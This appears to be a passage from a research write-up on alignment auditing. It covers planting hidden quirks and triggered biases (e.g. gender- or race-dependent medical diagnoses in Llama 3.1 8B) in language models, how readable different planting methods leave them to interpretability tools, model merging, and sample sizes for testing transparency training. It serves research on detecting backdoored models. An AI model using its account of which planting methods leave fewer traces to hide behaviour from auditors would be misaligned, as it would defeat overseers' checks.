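Models with similar quirk expression rates can differ in chat quality. Two Italian food models both showed the quirk on about 14% of relevant prompts, but the one trained with DPO scored 5.2 for chat quality, close to the original's 5.3, while the one trained on documents mixed with other data scored 3.7. Training on documents also left an obvious trace in the cake models. Between 22% and 25% of the words decoded from the document-trained models' activation changes were related to the quirk, including "recipe" and "Ingredient", compared with almost none for cake models whose quirk was planted by other methods.

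### Can these measures predict what a tool finds?

Wang and colleagues compared their measures with tool scores on 19 of the OLMo models. When they used the logit lens without an earlier checkpoint, models with better knowledge scores were easier to read (correlation 0.76), as were models with better chat quality (0.61) and natural reasoning (0.58). None of the measures reliably predicted the scores of activation oracles, or of the logit lens when it used the earlier checkpoint.

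DPO probably explains much of the pattern. DPO-trained models usually kept more of their abilities and scored higher on this version of the logit lens than models trained on demonstrations or documents, so we can't tell from 19 models whether either caused the other. The scores were also so low that a model could rank as relatively readable when an auditor would see almost nothing. In the original study, the logit lens without a checkpoint never put even 0.1% of the probability on quirk-related tokens.

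Retraining the 80 Pando models gave better evidence because the two models in each pair had the same decision tree. Changes in the measures explained 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens improved, beyond what tree depth explained.

In a simpler analysis of the original 80 models, more capable models seemed easier to audit with almost every tool, mainly because their planted rules were simpler. Some trees were simpler than they looked because several branches ended in the same answer, and simple rules are easier to guess and do less damage when planted. The same pattern appeared for an investigator who saw only ten correct answers and used no tool, and who therefore could not have been helped by the model's chat quality. Once Wang and colleagues accounted for the trees' true complexity, the correlations almost disappeared.

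They also built a more realistic set of models by using medical exam questions to plant biases in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Some models diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, some recommended aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients. An auditing agent investigated the 163 models in which the bias was strong enough and appeared mainly with its trigger.

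The measures predicted what the tools revealed, but in opposite directions for different biases. Among models with the racial bias, those with better medical accuracy had more bias-related words in their Jacobian lens readings (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, those with better chat quality had fewer (−0.40). The link to the agent's success was weaker. Of the 60 correlations Wang and colleagues calculated between a measure and the agent's score, only one remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests. Because these relationships vary, a developer can't correct for a difference in capability afterwards by subtracting a standard amount, so the two models have to be similar to begin with.

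### Merging a model back towards the original

To reduce the damage from planting, Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over direct imitation, advise against mixing in chat data by default, and propose merging the planted model with the original:

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*(original) + *qW*(planted)

*W* stands for the weights, and *q* is a number from 0 to 1. If a weight is 0.50 in the original and 0.60 after planting, setting *q* = 0.8 gives 0.58 without further training.

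Merging works because moving a model slightly back towards the original can restore other abilities without removing the quirk. In one model, the age bias appeared in 72% of relevant cases before merging and just as often at *q* = 0.8, but at 0.6 and below it was too weak to count as planted. As *q* fell, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's.

The average benefit was small because the DPO-trained models were already close to the original. For the age bias, merging raised the combined score from 0.958 to 0.970. Only 58 of 315 merged models passed the test for a strong enough bias, compared with 34 of 72 unmerged DPO models. But each attempt takes little compute, so a developer can try several values of *q* and keep one that works.

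Resemblance to the original model is also an imperfect standard of realism, because the original doesn't have the quirk and a model that acquired it naturally might differ from the original in other ways too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that developers could over-optimise these measures, as with any proxy.

### A comparison that allows for planting

Using the same planting recipe for transparency-trained and ordinary models may not make a comparison fair. For instance, a weight-sparse model might need a higher learning rate before the quirk appears as often as in an ordinary model, and the extra training could leave a more obvious trace.

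A forum proposal for measuring spillover is a starting point for a fairer test. The proposal is to take several methods for detecting misbehaviour in AuditBench's models, train the models against one method, and measure how much less they misbehave and how much worse the other methods become at detecting the misbehaviour that remains. Aether's experiments measured spillover on a single coding task, so the proposed experiment would test whether spillover also occurs across many quirks. To study transparency training, a developer could instead train the models to improve a readability metric and measure whether the other methods get better at detecting misbehaviour.

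The rate of misbehaviour and the share of it that the detector catches need to stay separate. Suppose a model misbehaves on 60% of relevant prompts and a detector catches 80% of these cases, so misbehaviour goes unnoticed on 12% of prompts. After training, the model misbehaves on 20% of prompts and the detector catches half of these cases. Unnoticed misbehaviour has fallen to 10% of prompts, even though the detector now misses half of the cases instead of a fifth.

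Even the second measurement can mislead, because the cases that remain may be harder to detect. Suppose 60 of every 100 bad answers are blatant and 40 are subtle, and a detector catches 90% of the blatant ones and 40% of the subtle ones. It catches 70% overall. If training removes all the blatant answers, the detector will catch only 40% of what is left, even though it is as good at catching subtle answers as it was before. The developer should therefore also compare the detector's catch rate before and after training on answers that are equally blatant, according to a judge who doesn't see the detector's scores.

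To test transparency training, the developer could make two copies of each planted model, then give one transparency training and the other the same amount of ordinary training, as in the proposed test on compiled transformers. If the method only works from the start of training, the developer would need to train one model with it and one without, then plant the quirk in both. This comparison is less controlled because the same planting recipe could affect the two models differently.

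The quirk should appear about equally often in both copies, and checking this requires many prompts. With 435 prompts per copy and a true rate of 30% in both, the measured rates would differ by chance by more than 5 percentage points about one time in nine. If the quirk is really stronger in one copy and sits in a separate set of added weights, the developer could scale those weights down, as in model merging, until the rates match.

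The copies should also have similar knowledge and chat quality, so that a less capable model isn't mistaken for a more readable one. But they should not have to pass the test for natural activations, because transparency training is supposed to change the activations. Requiring them to resemble the original model's could rule out the methods that work.

Each planting method should appear equally often in both groups, and the developer should report the gain for each method separately. In this invented example, two kinds of transparency training have the same average gain in uplift:

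| How the quirk was planted | Gain from training A | Gain from training B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 20 points | 11 points |
| Demonstrations | 18 points | 9 points |
| Integrated DPO | 1 point | 10 points |
| Distillation from a DPO-trained teacher | 1 point | 10 points |
| Average | 10 points | 10 points |

Training A may only make the traces of crude planting easier to see. Training B is more promising because it also helps with quirks that are usually hard to read. Training A would have ranked first if every quirk had been planted through documents.

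Investigators should not know the quirk or which training the model received. Hiding the training may be impossible, since anyone who can see the weights will notice that most are zero, but the judge scoring the investigator's answer needs to see only that answer. The developer should also include copies of the model with no quirk to count false alarms. *The Model Organism Lottery* also checked for lucky guesses by scoring investigators' answers about one quirk as if the model had a different one.

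Some investigators should see only the model's outputs, so that the developer can calculate uplift. These investigators can also reveal problems nobody anticipated, as the investigator with ten answers did for the Pando models.

The developer should choose the detectors and their layers, prompts and thresholds before seeing any results. In the submarine models, switching from the last layer to the one before it would reverse the ranking of some methods. A fixed layer could be unfair if transparency training moves information to another layer, so the developer could instead fix a rule in advance, such as using whichever layer works best on a separate set of models. Activation oracles need training, so, as with probes, results are worth reporting for both the original oracle and one refitted with equal effort on each copy.

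### How many models the comparison needs

Suppose investigators recover the quirk from 30% of ordinary models, and the developer wants to be able to detect a rise to 50%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using a two-sided test that gives a false positive 5% of the time. The number of independent models needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

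where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two recovery rates and *p* is their average. Here that gives

*n* = [1.96 × 0.693 + 0.84 × 0.678]² / 0.2² ≈ 93

The number rises quickly as the difference gets smaller:

| Recovery from ordinary models | Recovery after transparency training | Models needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 42 |
| 30% | 50% | 93 |
| 30% | 40% | 356 |
| 5% | 15% | 141 |

These figures cover only the investigators who use internal tools. Comparing uplift also requires estimating the two output-only rates. If both were 20%, and the developer used separate models for each of the four conditions, detecting a 20-point gain would take about 153 models per condition.

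Auditing more models is much more informative than running more audits on the same ones. AuditBench has 224 runs for each tool in each training group, with 16 runs on each of 14 models. If runs on the same model had a correlation of 0.5, the formula given earlier for correlated judges would make each model's 16 runs equivalent to about 1.9 independent runs, and all 224 equivalent to about 26. Repeated runs are still useful for averaging out chance variation in an investigator's results, which can be large. When Wang and colleagues ran the same RelP investigator five times on one Pando model, the accuracy of its rule ranged from 47% to 87%.

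Models that share a quirk are not independent either, because some quirks are easier to find than others. Suppose each group contains different quirks, with four models per quirk and a correlation of 0.5 between models that share a quirk. The developer would then need 2.5 times as many models, or about 233 per group instead of 93.

Using the same quirks in both groups is more efficient, since an easy quirk then helps both. With paired copies, the useful information comes from pairs in which investigators find the quirk in only one copy. If they find it only in the transparency-trained copy in 25% of pairs, and only in the ordinary copy in 5%, the recovery rates still differ by 20 points. The number of independent pairs needed is

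[1.96√*D* + 0.84√(*D* − 0.2²)]² / 0.2² ≈ 57

where *D* is the share of pairs with different outcomes, here 0.30. But transparency training may help with some quirks more than others, so pairs that share a quirk are also correlated. If there are four pairs per quirk and their differences have a correlation of 0.2, the developer needs about 92 pairs, covering 23 quirks.

A study of this size is feasible with small models. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, planting a quirk with extra training took about half an hour on one graphics processor, so 92 models would take about 46 processor-hours. Integrated DPO took about four hours on four processors, or nearly 1,500 processor-hours for 92 models. Distillation from DPO-trained teachers can produce quirks that are hard to read with much less compute. Transparency training and the audits would add to these totals, and models as large as AuditBench's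 would need far more compute.

AuditBench also has only 14 quirks. Under the same assumptions, a comparison with four pairs per quirk could reliably detect only gains of about 25 points or more. Adding more copies of the same quirks would make the estimate for those 14 more precise, but the developer would need new quirks to learn whether the training helps more generally.
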